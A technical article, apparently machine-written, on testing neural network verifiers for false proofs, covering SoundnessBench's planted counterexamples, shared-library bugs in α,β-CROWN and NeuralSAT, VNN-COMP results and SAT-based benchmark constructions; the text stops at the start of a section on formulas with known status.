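# Testing neural network verifiers for wrong answers: planted counterexamples, fuzzing and the VNN-COMP record

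## What a verifier claims, and why a false proof is hard to notice

A neural network verifier is a program that tries either to prove that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in a given region or to find an input on which it does not. Ordinary testing runs the network on a finite set of examples and reveals only the failures that those examples trigger. This is a serious limitation because a change too small for a person to see can alter the class that a network assigns to an image, and there are far too many such changes to try one by one. Researchers have therefore turned to formal verification, which establishes properties of programs by mathematical proof. More than a dozen neural network verifiers now exist, and like other large, intricate programs, they contain bugs. The most damaging bugs make a verifier report that it has proved a property that the network violates.

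### The verification problem

A network computes a function f from a vector of inputs to a vector of outputs. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, state the verification problem as the task of proving that

for all x in C, h(x) > 0.

Here C is the region of allowed inputs, and h(x) is a number, computed from the network's outputs, that is positive exactly when the network behaves as required on x. An input in C with h(x) ≤ 0 is a counterexample, and one counterexample refutes the property.

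The usual form of the problem is local robustness. Let x₀ be an input, such as a photograph, with correct label y, and let C be the set of inputs that differ from x₀ by at most ε in each coordinate. The number h(x) is the smallest margin by which the network's score for y exceeds its score for any other class. If h stays above 0 throughout C, no perturbation of at most ε per coordinate can change the label. Other properties come from engineering requirements. In ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, a network takes five measurements of two aircraft and gives the pilot one of five pieces of advice. One property forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*).

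Verifiers receive such problems as files. One file contains the network in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), the standard format. A second file specifies the region and the property in a language called VNN-LIB. In VNN-COMP, a yearly competition held since 2020, the organisers run many verifiers on the same queries. Each query (or instance) consists of one network, one property and one time limit.

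*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) explains that a VNN-LIB file describes the counterexample rather than the desired behaviour. Sat (satisfiable) therefore means that a counterexample exists and the property fails, while unsat means that no counterexample exists and the property holds. A verifier that reaches neither conclusion answers unknown, times out or stops with an error.

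### Soundness and completeness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the usual definitions. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Either is easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers unknown is sound but useless. A program that searches for a counterexample for a minute and answers unsat if it finds none is complete by this definition, because it reports every true property as true, but it is not sound. As Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) stress in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, a verifier has to prove that no counterexample can exist, and failing to find one is not a proof. Incompleteness leaves the user without an answer, whereas a false unsat from an unsound verifier gives the user misplaced confidence in the network.

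These definitions apply to algorithms, and papers that introduce a verification method often prove it sound. Users, however, run a program that implements the method. Elsaleh and Katz (2023) observe in *DelBugV* that the techniques in modern verifiers are typically sound in theory, but that implementation bugs still cause wrong answers. A proof that the bounds for a layer are valid does not cover the code that computes them, the code that reads the layer from a file, or the library that the code calls.

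A verifier can also be wrong about a deployed network without having a soundness bug, which is a fault in the verifier itself. Most verifiers reason about the network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed network computes with floating-point numbers of limited precision. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for the real-valued function and unsound for the deployed network.

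### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

f(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

The property is f(x) > 0 and the region is [−2, 1]. Since ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is the absolute value of x, the graph of f is a tent with its peak at x = 0. The property fails for every x from −2, where f is −0.5, to −1.5, where f is 0, so the correct answer is sat. Nobody can draw the graph for a network with thousands of neurons, so the verifier has to calculate.

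Its basic tool is bound propagation, which computes limits on each layer's values from the limits on the layer before it. In the simplest version, the limits are intervals. If x lies in [−2, 1], then ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1] and ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 2], so f lies between 1.5 − 1 − 2 = −1.5 and 1.5. The true minimum is −0.5. The interval bound is lower because it combines the worst case for the first neuron, x = 1, with the worst case for the second, x = −2, although x cannot take both values at once. A lower bound of −1.5 doesn't show whether the true minimum is above or below 0.

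This looseness can also prevent a verifier from proving true properties. Bunel and colleagues use a very similar toy network with two inputs, each in [−2, 2], and ask whether its output always exceeds −5. It does, since the minimum is −4, but plain intervals give a lower bound of only −8, which is too loose to prove it. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, concede that such bounds "can be quite weak for general networks". A verifier that relies on bound propagation alone can therefore justify only two answers, proven and unknown. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalisation of neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, includes a check of this kind.

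Leading verifiers use tighter linear bounds and add branch and bound, which splits a query into smaller ones until each can be decided. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes two ways to split a query, by cutting the input region or by fixing whether a particular neuron is active (its input is positive) or inactive. In the example, both have the same effect because a cut at x = 0 leaves each neuron in a single state on each side, and the intervals become exact.

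| Region | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Range of f | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 1] | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | −1.5 to 1.5 (bound only) | undecided |
| [0, 1] | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | proven |
| [−2, 0] | 0 | 0 to 2 | −0.5 to 1.5 | counterexample at x = −2 |

The right half is safe, with f at least 0.5. The left half contains x = −2, where f = −0.5, and the verifier returns sat.

Suppose that a bug removes the left half from the list of open subproblems. The verifier proves the right half, finds the list empty and answers unsat without having checked the left half, even though every calculation it performed was correct. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) states that the original query is satisfiable if and only if at least one subproblem is. An unsat answer therefore depends on every branch, which makes branch and bound vulnerable to this kind of bug.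 The number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and verifiers prune aggressively to keep it down.

A search for counterexamples could have missed the error. The standard search, projected gradient descent (PGD), is an adversarial attack that starts from some input, moves step by step in the direction in which h falls, and returns to the edge of the region whenever a step leaves it. From x = 0.5, the function falls towards the right, so the attack moves to x = 1, where f = 0.5, and stops without finding a counterexample. The slope at 0.5 doesn't show that there is a lower point on the other side of the peak.

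The attack runs to x = −2 and succeeds from any negative starting point. Two thirds of the region is negative, so ten independent random starts would all fail only about once in 59,000 tries. Restarts work well in this small example, but in a network with many inputs, the starting points that lead to a counterexample may make up a tiny part of the region, and restarts give no comparable guarantee.

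Many verifiers run an attack before they begin the computationally intensive proof, as Zhou and colleagues note. A verifier with the lost-branch bug and a ten-start attack would nearly always correctly answer sat on this query, because the attack would find a counterexample before the faulty code ran. Testing a verifier on easy counterexamples therefore reveals very little about whether its proof procedure is sound.

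### Why only one of the two answers is easy to check

A sat answer comes with a counterexample that anyone can check. The verifier reports x = −2, and a reader can confirm that −2 lies in [−2, 1] and run the network on it to get −0.5. This takes one evaluation of the network and requires no trust in the verifier. If the reported input lies outside the region, or its output satisfies the property, the counterexample is invalid and the answer is a false sat. The check is usually conclusive, but when the output is very close to 0, rounding can put two implementations of the same network on different sides of 0.

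An unsat answer has no such evidence attached. It covers every point in the region, and there are too many points to run. The faulty verifier prints the same "unsat" that a correct verifier prints after a real proof. A million test inputs could all pass even if the answer is wrong, because counterexamples may be rare. Sat and unsat answers differ in this way because the verification problem is NP-complete, even for simple ReLU networks. A counterexample is quick to check once found, but nobody knows how to give a short, easily checked proof of absence for all queries.

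A false proof is hardest to notice on hard queries, where verifiers are most useful. Kaulen and colleagues state that the correct answer to a competition query (its ground truth) is generally unknown in advance. If one tool answers unsat on a hard query while every other tool times out and attacks find no counterexample, the answers alone don't show whether the result is a real advance or a bug.

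### Where the bugs enter

Only some mistakes can cause a false unsat. If a mistake makes the bounds looser than necessary, the verifier proves less and answers unknown more often. A false unsat can result when a mistake makes the bounds too tight, leaves out part of the region or replaces the network with a different one. Such mistakes can occur at every stage between reading the file and reporting the answer.

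A verifier first parses its input files. In the example, a parser that loses the minus sign in "x ≥ −2" would leave the constraints x ≥ 2 and x ≤ 1. No input meets both, so the verifier would correctly answer unsat for these constraints, but they are not the ones in the file. The file formats have made such errors more likely. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version of VNN-LIB had no formal syntax, so developers implemented incompatible variants. The new version has a grammar, a type system and a formal semantics.

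ONNX also still lacks a formal semantics that defines what each layer computes. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that its documentation explains the convolution operator, a basic component of image networks, in a single sentence without a mathematical definition. Developers fill such gaps with assumptions. Two leading verifiers reported false proofs because of an assumption about average-pooling layers in a library they share.

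Bound formulas are a third source of error, because developers usually write separate code for each type of layer, which Cordeiro and colleagues call repetitive and error-prone work. In the example, one small mistake is enough to produce a false proof. When x ranges over [−2, 1], −x ranges over [−1, 2], because multiplying by a negative weight swaps the two ends. Code that omits the swap records 2 as the lower limit of −x and −1 as the upper limit. The upper limit of ReLU(−x) then becomes 0, the lower bound on f becomes 1.5 − 1 − 0 = 0.5, and the verifier returns unsat without splitting.

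A verifier can lose a subproblem during branching, as described above, or discard one because of a faulty pruning rule. Many verifiers also use external solvers, such as the commercial optimiser Gurobi, for part of the work. A fault in the solver, or in how the verifier translates a problem for it, carries over into the answer. Zhou and colleagues recall that one tool's perfect score on a set of transformer networks in 2023 resulted from an error of this kind.

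Finally, floating-point arithmetic can make a verifier give a wrong answer even when its code contains no logical mistake. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluates to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Such errors are usually tiny, but they can invalidate a proof that holds by a tiny margin. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) constructed images for which a verifier claimed robustness but the running network changed its classification.

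### Test oracles

To find a false unsat, a tester needs an independent way to tell that the verifier's answer is wrong. Software engineers call this a test oracle, and several are available for neural network verifiers.

- A run of the network refutes an unsat answer whenever an attack, or anyone else, produces a valid counterexample.
- A second verifier serves as an oracle in differential testing, where the tester gives several tools the same query and investigates every disagreement.
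- A change to the query that must leave the answer unchanged serves in metamorphic testing, where two different answers reveal an error in at least one of them.
- A proof certificate records the reasoning behind an unsat answer so that a separate, simpler program can check it.
- A known answer, fixed when the query was built, needs no comparison with any tool.

Disagreements between verifiers are easy to look for and often easy to resolve. Elsaleh and Katz note that when one verifier returns sat and another returns unsat, running the network on the claimed counterexample shows which is wrong. But this method misses errors that verifiers share, which can happen when they use the same library, and it can't be used when only one verifier returns an answer.

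Proof certificates come closest to removing the asymmetry. For the right half of the example, a certificate would combine f = 1.5 − x with x ≤ 1 to obtain f ≥ 0.5, which contradicts the condition f ≤ 0 that defines a counterexample. The checker verifies a calculation like this for every branch and confirms that the branches together cover the region, so it would detect that [−2, 0] was missing. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced the approach for verifiers that combine linear programming with case splitting. The paper also cautions that a failed check does not establish a false unsat, because the answer may be right and only the recorded proof defective.

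The method is limited for now, mainly because most verifiers are not built to produce certificates. Certificates also tend to be extremely large. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) reduced their size by 37 to 82 percent on average across several benchmarks, but verification took 7 to 20 percent longer.

Researchers can test any verifier by running it on problems with known answers and counting the wrong verdicts. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general-purpose program verifiers, which analyse source code instead of ONNX files, on 912 pieces of neural network code. The tools gave 225 wrong verdicts, about 3 percent of the total. In 215 of these, the tool reported a violation that did not exist. The other ten, all from one tool, declared unsafe code safe, and nobody could have identified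 them without the known answers. These proportions may not hold for specialised neural network verifiers.

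## SoundnessBench: networks trained to hide a counterexample

It is easy to make a query with a known counterexample by drawing a region around any input that a network misclassifies. But an attack would usually find that counterexample before the proof starts, so Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench from networks whose counterexamples the usual attacks miss. If a verifier also misses the counterexample, it has to run its proof procedure, and if it then answers unsat, it has a soundness bug.

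### Planting the counterexample

Each network in SoundnessBench learns only twenty inputs. Zhou and colleagues draw every coordinate of these inputs uniformly from [−1, 1] and give each input one of two labels at random. Around each input they place a box that extends ε (0.2 or 0.5) in every direction, and they redraw the inputs until no two boxes overlap. Each box gives one query, in which a verifier must decide whether the network assigns the correct label everywhere inside the box.

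In ten of the twenty boxes, SoundnessBench then chooses a point to become a counterexample. Each coordinate of this point differs from the centre by between 0.98ε and ε, in a random direction. With ε = 0.5, every coordinate moves by between 0.49 and 0.5, so the point lies very near a corner of the box. It is placed far from the centre because the network must learn different labels for the two. The point can be near any corner, and a box with 25 inputs has more than 33 million of them.

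Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first applies to the ten planted points and is meant to make the network misclassify them by a small margin. For one point, it is

max(0, s_correct − s_wrong + λ), with λ = 0.01,

where s_correct and s_wrong are the network's scores for the two labels. If the wrong label leads by 0.004, the loss is 0.006, and training pushes the lead up. Once the lead reaches 0.01, the loss is 0 and the pressure stops. (The formula as printed in the paper takes s_correct at the centre of the box, although the condition that it should enforce compares both scores at the planted point.)

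The second loss, adversarial training, applies to all twenty boxes. In each of 5,000 rounds, a PGD attack with up to 150 restarts of 150 steps searches each box for the worst point, and training then pushes the network towards the correct label there. Zhou and colleagues keep a sliding window of the points from the last 300 rounds and train on all of them together, up to 6,000 per round.

After training, SoundnessBench checks that each planted point is a counterexample and attacks its box much harder than before. It uses PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, followed by AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. If either finds any counterexample in the box, planted or not, SoundnessBench discards the query.

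### Why the two losses conflict

The planted point lies inside a box where adversarial training rewards the correct label everywhere. Another loss rewards the wrong label at that point, so the network can satisfy both only if its output changes sharply over a short distance.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, makes the counterexample harder to hide. This loss keeps falling as the wrong label's lead grows, so training keeps enlarging the lead. Zhou and colleagues found that a large lead makes the counterexample easier for attacks to find, so they capped the lead at 0.01.

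The sliding window addresses a different problem. When the network trains only on the newest attack points, correcting it at one point often undoes a correction made at another a few rounds earlier. The SoundnessBench paper measures both effects on its smallest convolutional architecture. The table gives the average number of hidden counterexamples per network, out of ten, over five training runs.

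| ε | Inputs | Cross-entropy instead of margin loss | Window of 1 or 10 | Window of 100 | Full method (window of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 1.2 | 0 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| 0.2 | 75 | 1.2 | 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.4 | 0 | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 6.6 | 5.8 |

The window is necessary, and one of ten past rounds is too short. The best length is less clear, since 100 rounds did slightly better than 300 in the last row. Most of the yield also comes from the margin loss.

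The four networks of this architecture in the published benchmark contain 9, 9, 10 and 8 hidden counterexamples, which is more than the five-run average in three of the four cases. The number also varies between runs for other architectures. Five runs gave 9, 10, 9, 9 and 4 for an average-pooling network, and 10, 10, 8, 9 and 8 for a small vision transformer. Developers using this method to train new networks will probably need to repeat some runs.

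### What the benchmark contains

SoundnessBench has 26 networks from nine architectures. All 260 planted points became counterexamples, but the attacks found a counterexample in 54 of the boxes, which left 206 usable queries. Twenty-two networks kept at least seven queries each, but the other four kept 4, 1, 1 and 0, which isn't apparent from the totals.

| Type of network | Networks | Hidden counterexamples | Verifiers that answered unsat falsely |
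|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ReLU | 12 | 106 | none |
| Fully connected, ReLU | 4 | 31 | none |
| Convolutional with average pooling | 4 | 20 | α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT |
| Convolutional, tanh | 2 | 18 | Marabou 2023 |
| Convolutional, sigmoid | 2 | 11 | none |
| Vision transformer | 2 | 20 | Marabou 2023 |

The networks are deliberately small, with at most 75 inputs. The paper compares the benchmark to fuzzing, where artificial inputs expose bugs as well as realistic ones do. On large networks, most verifiers would time out or reject the file, leaving no answer to check.

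The ten boxes without a planted point supply the 260 queries that Zhou and colleagues call regular instances. Their main purpose is to prevent guessing. If every query had a counterexample and developers knew it, a team could suppress unsat answers on this benchmark and obtain a perfect record from a faulty verifier. A tool that never answers unsat leaves unsolved any regular instances that its competitors may prove.

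The correct answers to the regular instances are uncertain because they have been checked only with attacks. But if a verifier proves some of a network's regular instances, its proof procedure can finish on queries of that kind, so the absence of a proof for the same network's planted instances is stronger evidence that the verifier is sound.

### The false proofs

Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per query. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT twice each, once splitting queries by the state of individual neurons (activation splitting) and once by dividing the input region (input splitting). They also ran PyRAT and the 2023 and 2024 competition versions of Marabou. They included the older Marabou because the newer one does not support vision transformers.

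The paper reports the results as percentages, but the number of planted queries behind them varies widely. On one average-pooling network with a single planted query, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both have a false unsat rate of 100 percent with either activation or input splitting. On another with nine planted queries, both tools answered unsat on all nine with activation splitting. With input splitting, α,β-CROWN did so on six and NeuralSAT on three. There were no false unsat answers on a third average-pooling network, which has ten planted queries.

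Marabou 2023 wrongly answered unsat on all ten planted queries for one tanh network and on 19 of the 20 planted queries for vision transformers. PyRAT and Marabou 2024 gave no false unsat answers. All configurations together gave 60 false unsat answers on 39 different queries.

The answers do not depend much on chance. Zhou and colleagues repeated the α,β-CROWN runs on two average-pooling networks with five random seeds, and the false unsat answers on one of them recurred every time. Their labels for these two networks do not match the main results, so the repeated runs are better evidence that the bug exists than for any particular count of false answers.

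### The average-pooling bug

Both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, and the SoundnessBench paper traces the false proofs on average-pooling networks to it. An average-pooling layer replaces groups of neighbouring values with their averages. The kernel size is the number of values in a group, and the stride is the distance from the start of one group to the start of the next. When the two are equal, as they often are, the groups lie side by side. The library treated them as always equal and gave no warning when they were not.

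A small invented example shows how this can produce a false proof. Let a layer have five inputs, a kernel size of 2 and a stride of 3. Its outputs are

(x₁ + x₂)/2 and (x₄ + x₅)/2.

Code that assumes a stride of 2 instead computes bounds for

(x₁ + x₂)/2 and (x₃ + x₄)/2.

Both versions have two outputs, so the next layer accepts either, and the program does not crash.

Suppose that x₁ to x₄ each range over [0, 1], that x₅ ranges over [2, 3], and that the property is

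h = 1.8 − (second output) > 0.

At the centre of this region, where x₄ is 0.5 and x₅ is 2.5, the second output is 1.5 and h is 0.3, so the network behaves correctly. At x₄ = 1 and x₅ = 3, however, the second output is 2 and h is −0.2, so the correct answer is sat.

The faulty code averages x₃ and x₄, neither of which exceeds 1. It computes an upper bound of 1 for the second output and a lower bound of 0.8 for h, so the verifier returns unsat. Every step after the choice of inputs is correct. Branch and bound would not fix the error, because the code would use the wrong groups in each smaller region too.

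The two verifiers failed at once because they share a library. NeuralSAT organises its search differently from α,β-CROWN, but that doesn't help when both tools take their bounds from the same faulty function. Differential testing with only these two tools would have missed the error wherever both returned unsat.

Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to the developers of auto_LiRPA, who corrected how the library handles average pooling. Both verifiers have since adopted the corrected version. Some of those developers also worked on the benchmark, which probably made it faster to trace a wrong answer to its cause.

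### The unexplained Marabou failures

Nobody has established the cause of Marabou 2023's errors, though its developers suspect the way it interacts with Gurobi's quadratic programming engine. The same version had a perfect reported score on vision transformers in the 2023 competition.

Marabou 2023 reported every regular instance of the vision transformers as verified, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT verified none. Zhou and colleagues mark Marabou's results as probably unsound. Without the planted queries, these results would have looked like a large advance in verifying transformers.

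Marabou 2024, the newer version, gave no false unsat on the tanh networks, but it also failed to prove any regular tanh instance, so this result doesn't show that the developers removed the fault. It can't run vision transformers, so the two versions can't be compared on them.

### How serious a bug has to be before it shows

Finding real bugs shows that the method works, but not how many bugs it misses. To investigate this, Zhou and colleagues put two artificial bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, both using input splitting. They ran the buggy verifiers on the four networks of their smallest convolutional architecture, which have 36 planted queries in total, and looked for the mildest version of each bug that caused a false unsat.

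The first bug shrinks the region by reducing ε to (1 − α)ε, and pulls the bounds on each intermediate layer towards the values at the centre by the same fraction α. The smallest α that produced at least one false unsat was between 0.26 and 0.50, depending on the network and the verifier. The smallest α that produced unsat on every planted query of a network was between 0.31 and 0.75.

These thresholds are high. Every coordinate of a planted point is at least 0.98ε from the centre, so a verifier that shrinks the region's radius by 3 percent (α = 0.03) no longer examines that point and is already unsound. But the benchmark did not reveal the error until the verifier had cut the radius by at least a quarter and tightened its intermediate bounds to match. Below that level, the remaining problem was still so hard that the verifier ran out of time before it could give the wrong answer.

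The second bug resembles the lost branch in the previous section's one-input example. After each round of splitting, the verifier discards a random fraction β of the new subproblems. It returned at least one false unsat once β reached a value between 0.38 and 0.45, and a β of at most 0.46 was enough to make it return unsat for every planted query of a network.

Here too, the verifier goes wrong long before the error is visible. With β = 0.1, the subproblem that contains the planted point has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, chance of surviving twenty rounds of splitting, so the verifier would lose the counterexample in most runs of that depth. But if each split produces two subproblems and the bug removes a tenth of them, 1.8 remain on average, and the list of open subproblems keeps growing unless the verifier can prove enough of them. The bug itself stops the growth only when β approaches 0.5.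 This rough model fits the narrow range of the measured thresholds.

The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that SoundnessBench detects errors that make a hard query easy. The paper presents it as evidence that the benchmark is effective, which is a broader claim. The benchmark can miss an error that removes the counterexample but leaves the rest of the query hard, and the training that hides the counterexample also makes the benchmark's queries hard.

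### What a clean result is worth

The results on planted queries confirm this. Zhou and colleagues report the share of correct sat answers as averages over networks, and most of these averages match only one set of counts. Marabou's averages match several, so the table gives ranges for it.

| Verifier | Planted queries | False unsat | Correct sat | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, activation splitting | 206 | 10 | 10 | 186 |
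| α,β-CROWN, input splitting | 206 | 7 | 7 | 192 |
| NeuralSAT, activation splitting | 206 | 10 | 6 | 190 |
| NeuralSAT, input splitting | 206 | 4 | 10 | 192 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 | 0 | 186 |
| Marabou 2023 | 206 | 29 | 3 to 12 | 165 to 174 |
| Marabou 2024 | 186 | 0 | 3 to 21 | 165 to 183 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT left about nine in ten planted queries unanswered. PyRAT decided none of the 186 it could run, so its error-free record includes no correct answers on planted queries.

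An undecided query is stronger evidence of soundness when the verifier can prove other properties of the same network. On the ReLU networks without pooling, PyRAT proved 32 of 160 regular instances and α,β-CROWN with activation splitting proved 58. A bug that greatly tightened the bounds for ReLU or convolution layers would probably have made the verifiers return unsat on some of the planted queries for those networks too, so the absence of false proofs is mild evidence that no such bug exists.

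The evidence is much weaker for the tanh networks and vision transformers. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT proved no regular instance for the tanh networks, and α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved none for the vision transformers. If a tool can't complete any proof for a kind of network within 100 seconds, its lack of false proofs there is almost no evidence that the code handling that network is correct.

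Even the 206 queries that do test something are not independent, because a bug in how a verifier handles one type of layer tends to affect every query on a network with that layer. The results follow this pattern, as Marabou 2023 failed on all ten planted queries of one tanh network and on none of the eight of the other. The 60 false unsat answers appear to come from two or three faults, one in auto_LiRPA and one or two in Marabou.

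The difference matters when someone draws a conclusion from a clean record. Suppose that a verifier gives false unsat answers on an unknown share p of queries like these. If n independent queries reveal no error, the largest p that remains compatible with this at the 95 percent level is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 206, the limit is 1.4 percent. If a verifier gets either all or none of the queries on a network right, n is only 25, the number of networks with at least one planted query, and the limit rises to 11 percent. If bugs affect whole architectures, n is 9 and the limit is 28 percent. These figures are rough, because the architectures are not a random sample of the networks that people verify, and the calculation counts undecided queries as passed tests. Both make a clean result weaker evidence of soundness than the limits suggest.

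Ten more queries on an existing network therefore add little, and a benchmark gains more from a network with a different layer or a familiar layer with unusual settings. The average-pooling bug appeared only when the stride differed from the kernel size, so a benchmark that always kept the two equal would have missed it even with thousands of planted queries.

### Could rounding excuse a false proof?

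A developer might object that a counterexample so well hidden is only a numerical accident. Zhou and colleagues measured how far the planted points are from the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes from wrong to correct. The mean distance, measured as the largest change in any coordinate, was 0.00026 in one average-pooling network and 0.00073 in one vision transformer. Both distances are small compared with the boxes, which extend 0.5 and 0.2 from their centres, respectively.

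A cube that extends 0.00026 around a point fills only about 10⁻⁸² of a box with 25 inputs and ε = 0.5, which helps to explain why attacks fail. The misclassified pocket may reach further in some directions, but random sampling has no realistic chance of finding it, and an attack succeeds only if the network's slope happens to lead there.

Rounding the coordinates of a typical planted point would not move it across the boundary, because rounding works on a much smaller scale. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.00000012 apart, so a distance of 0.00026 spans more than 2,000 of them. Rounding would not usually move the point out of the box either. If the perturbations were drawn uniformly, the coordinate closest to the edge in this network is on average about 0.0004 away from it.

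The wrong label's lead in the output is slightly less certain. Training aims for a lead of 0.01, far above the rounding error expected in networks of this size, but the paper does not list the leads that the planted points reached. The published distances are also averages from two networks, and the PGD search that produced them may have missed a closer point on the boundary. An individual counterexample could therefore be much more fragile than the average.

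A tester can check for rounding error with little computation by evaluating the network at the planted point in double precision, or with rigorous bounds on the rounding error, and seeing whether the wrong label still leads. There is little need for this check on the average-pooling failures, because a known logical error accounts for them. The cause of the Marabou 2023 failures is unknown, so the check could rule out rounding, the most obvious defence, although it would be strange for rounding to cause 29 failures concentrated in three networks.

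### The 2026 competition version

SoundnessBench has since become part of VNN-COMP. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a version with 60 queries, only some of which contain deliberately hidden counterexamples. The queries cover a simple feedforward network and a residual network, in which some connections skip layers. The α,β-CROWN team, which also competes, proposed this version.

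The networks in the competition version use fully connected and convolutional layers, ReLU and operations that rearrange values, because most verifiers support these. This lets more tools take part, but it leaves out networks with average pooling, tanh or attention, which produced all 60 false unsat answers in the original experiments. The 137 planted queries on ReLU networks without these features produced none. The competition version also has two networks instead of 26, so it covers far less variety and could miss more bugs.

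Seven of the thirteen tools appear in the results.

| Tool | Accepted unsat | Accepted sat | Penalised | No answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 7 | 530 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 0 | 440 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 | 210 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 46 | 140 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 | 140 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 110 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 25 | −930 |

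The nine penalties may not all be for false proofs. Ladner and colleagues count wrong answers and missing counterexamples together, so we cannot tell from the totals alone whether NeuralSAT proved eight false properties or reported eight counterexamples that failed the check. The accepted unsat answers could also be wrong, since the organisers did not yet score against answers known in advance. However, five tools each have exactly 14 accepted unsat answers, which suggests that they proved the same 14 queries and that most or all of the remaining 46 have counterexamples.

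In the original experiments, α,β-CROWN found at most 10 of 206 hidden counterexamples in either configuration. In the competition, as the sat column shows, it found 45, and Vibecheck, a new tool from a different group, found 39. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that runs PGD and then bound propagation without branching, found none, so the counterexamples are still hidden from a plain attack. SuperSimple also proved 11 of the 14 queries that the stronger tools proved, so most of those are easy.

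SoundnessBench becomes less informative about soundness as attacks get better at finding counterexamples, because fewer queries then test the verifier's proof procedure. Zhou and colleagues anticipated this and propose checking the hidden counterexamples against each new attack that verifiers adopt. If an attack finds them, the team would train new networks with that attack in place of PGD, with no other change to the method.

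## Queries whose answer is known by construction: SAT ReLU and provably robust instances

A planted counterexample tests a verifier for little besides false unsat answers. The correct answer to every planted query is sat, so these queries can't show whether a verifier reports violations too readily or fails to prove true properties. SoundnessBench also contains regular instances, but Zhou and colleagues checked these only with attacks. When a verifier times out on one of them, nobody knows whether the property is false or the verifier failed to prove a true one.

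Testing for false sat answers and missed proofs requires queries for which unsat is certainly correct. Two designs guarantee this mathematically. SAT ReLU builds networks from logical formulas already known to have a solution or not. The other design builds each network around an inequality that rules out counterexamples.

### From a formula to a network

A Boolean formula combines variables that are either true or false, and it is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes it true. SAT ReLU uses formulas made of clauses, and such a formula is true if all its clauses are true. A clause is a list of literals, each a variable or its negation, and it is true if at least one literal is true.

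The benchmark belongs to the regular track of VNN-COMP, where Kaulen and colleagues list its application as "Verifier Test", the label that SoundnessBench also carries. Its networks there have between 2 and 100 inputs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* explains the construction for a version in C code. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs between 0 and 1, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLU neurons, and two outputs:

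y₁ = 1 − (sum over clauses of ReLU(1 − sum of the clause's literals))

y₂ = sum over variables of (ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1))

A variable x contributes x to its clause and a negated variable contributes 1 − x. A counterexample is an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. The published code matches these formulas. One of its files, for 21 variables and 126 clauses, has 168 neurons (126 + 2 × 21) in the first layer and checks exactly these two conditions.

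The first output can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only if the literals of every clause add up to at least 1. In the second output, the term for each variable x is its distance to the nearer of 0 and 1, which is x when x is at most 0.5 and 1 − x otherwise. The sum of these terms is 0 only when every input is 0 or 1. At such a point, the literals of a clause add up to at least 1 if and only if at least one of them is true, so the counterexamples are exactly the satisfying assignments.

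Take the two clauses (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂), which are both true whenever x₂ is true. The network has two inputs and six hidden neurons, and its first output is

y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

| x₁ | x₂ | y₁ | y₂ | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | no |

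The last two rows show why the network needs a second output. Setting every input to 0.5 gives y₁ = 1 for any formula whose clauses all have at least two literals, whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

An earlier version of this second condition was wrong. The proof that neural network verification is NP-complete tried to force inputs towards 0 or 1 by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) ≤ ε for a small ε, but every x between 0 and 1 meets this requirement, as the same paper points out. A benchmark built on it would have labelled some queries unsat even though they had a counterexample at 0.5.

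### Formulas with a known status

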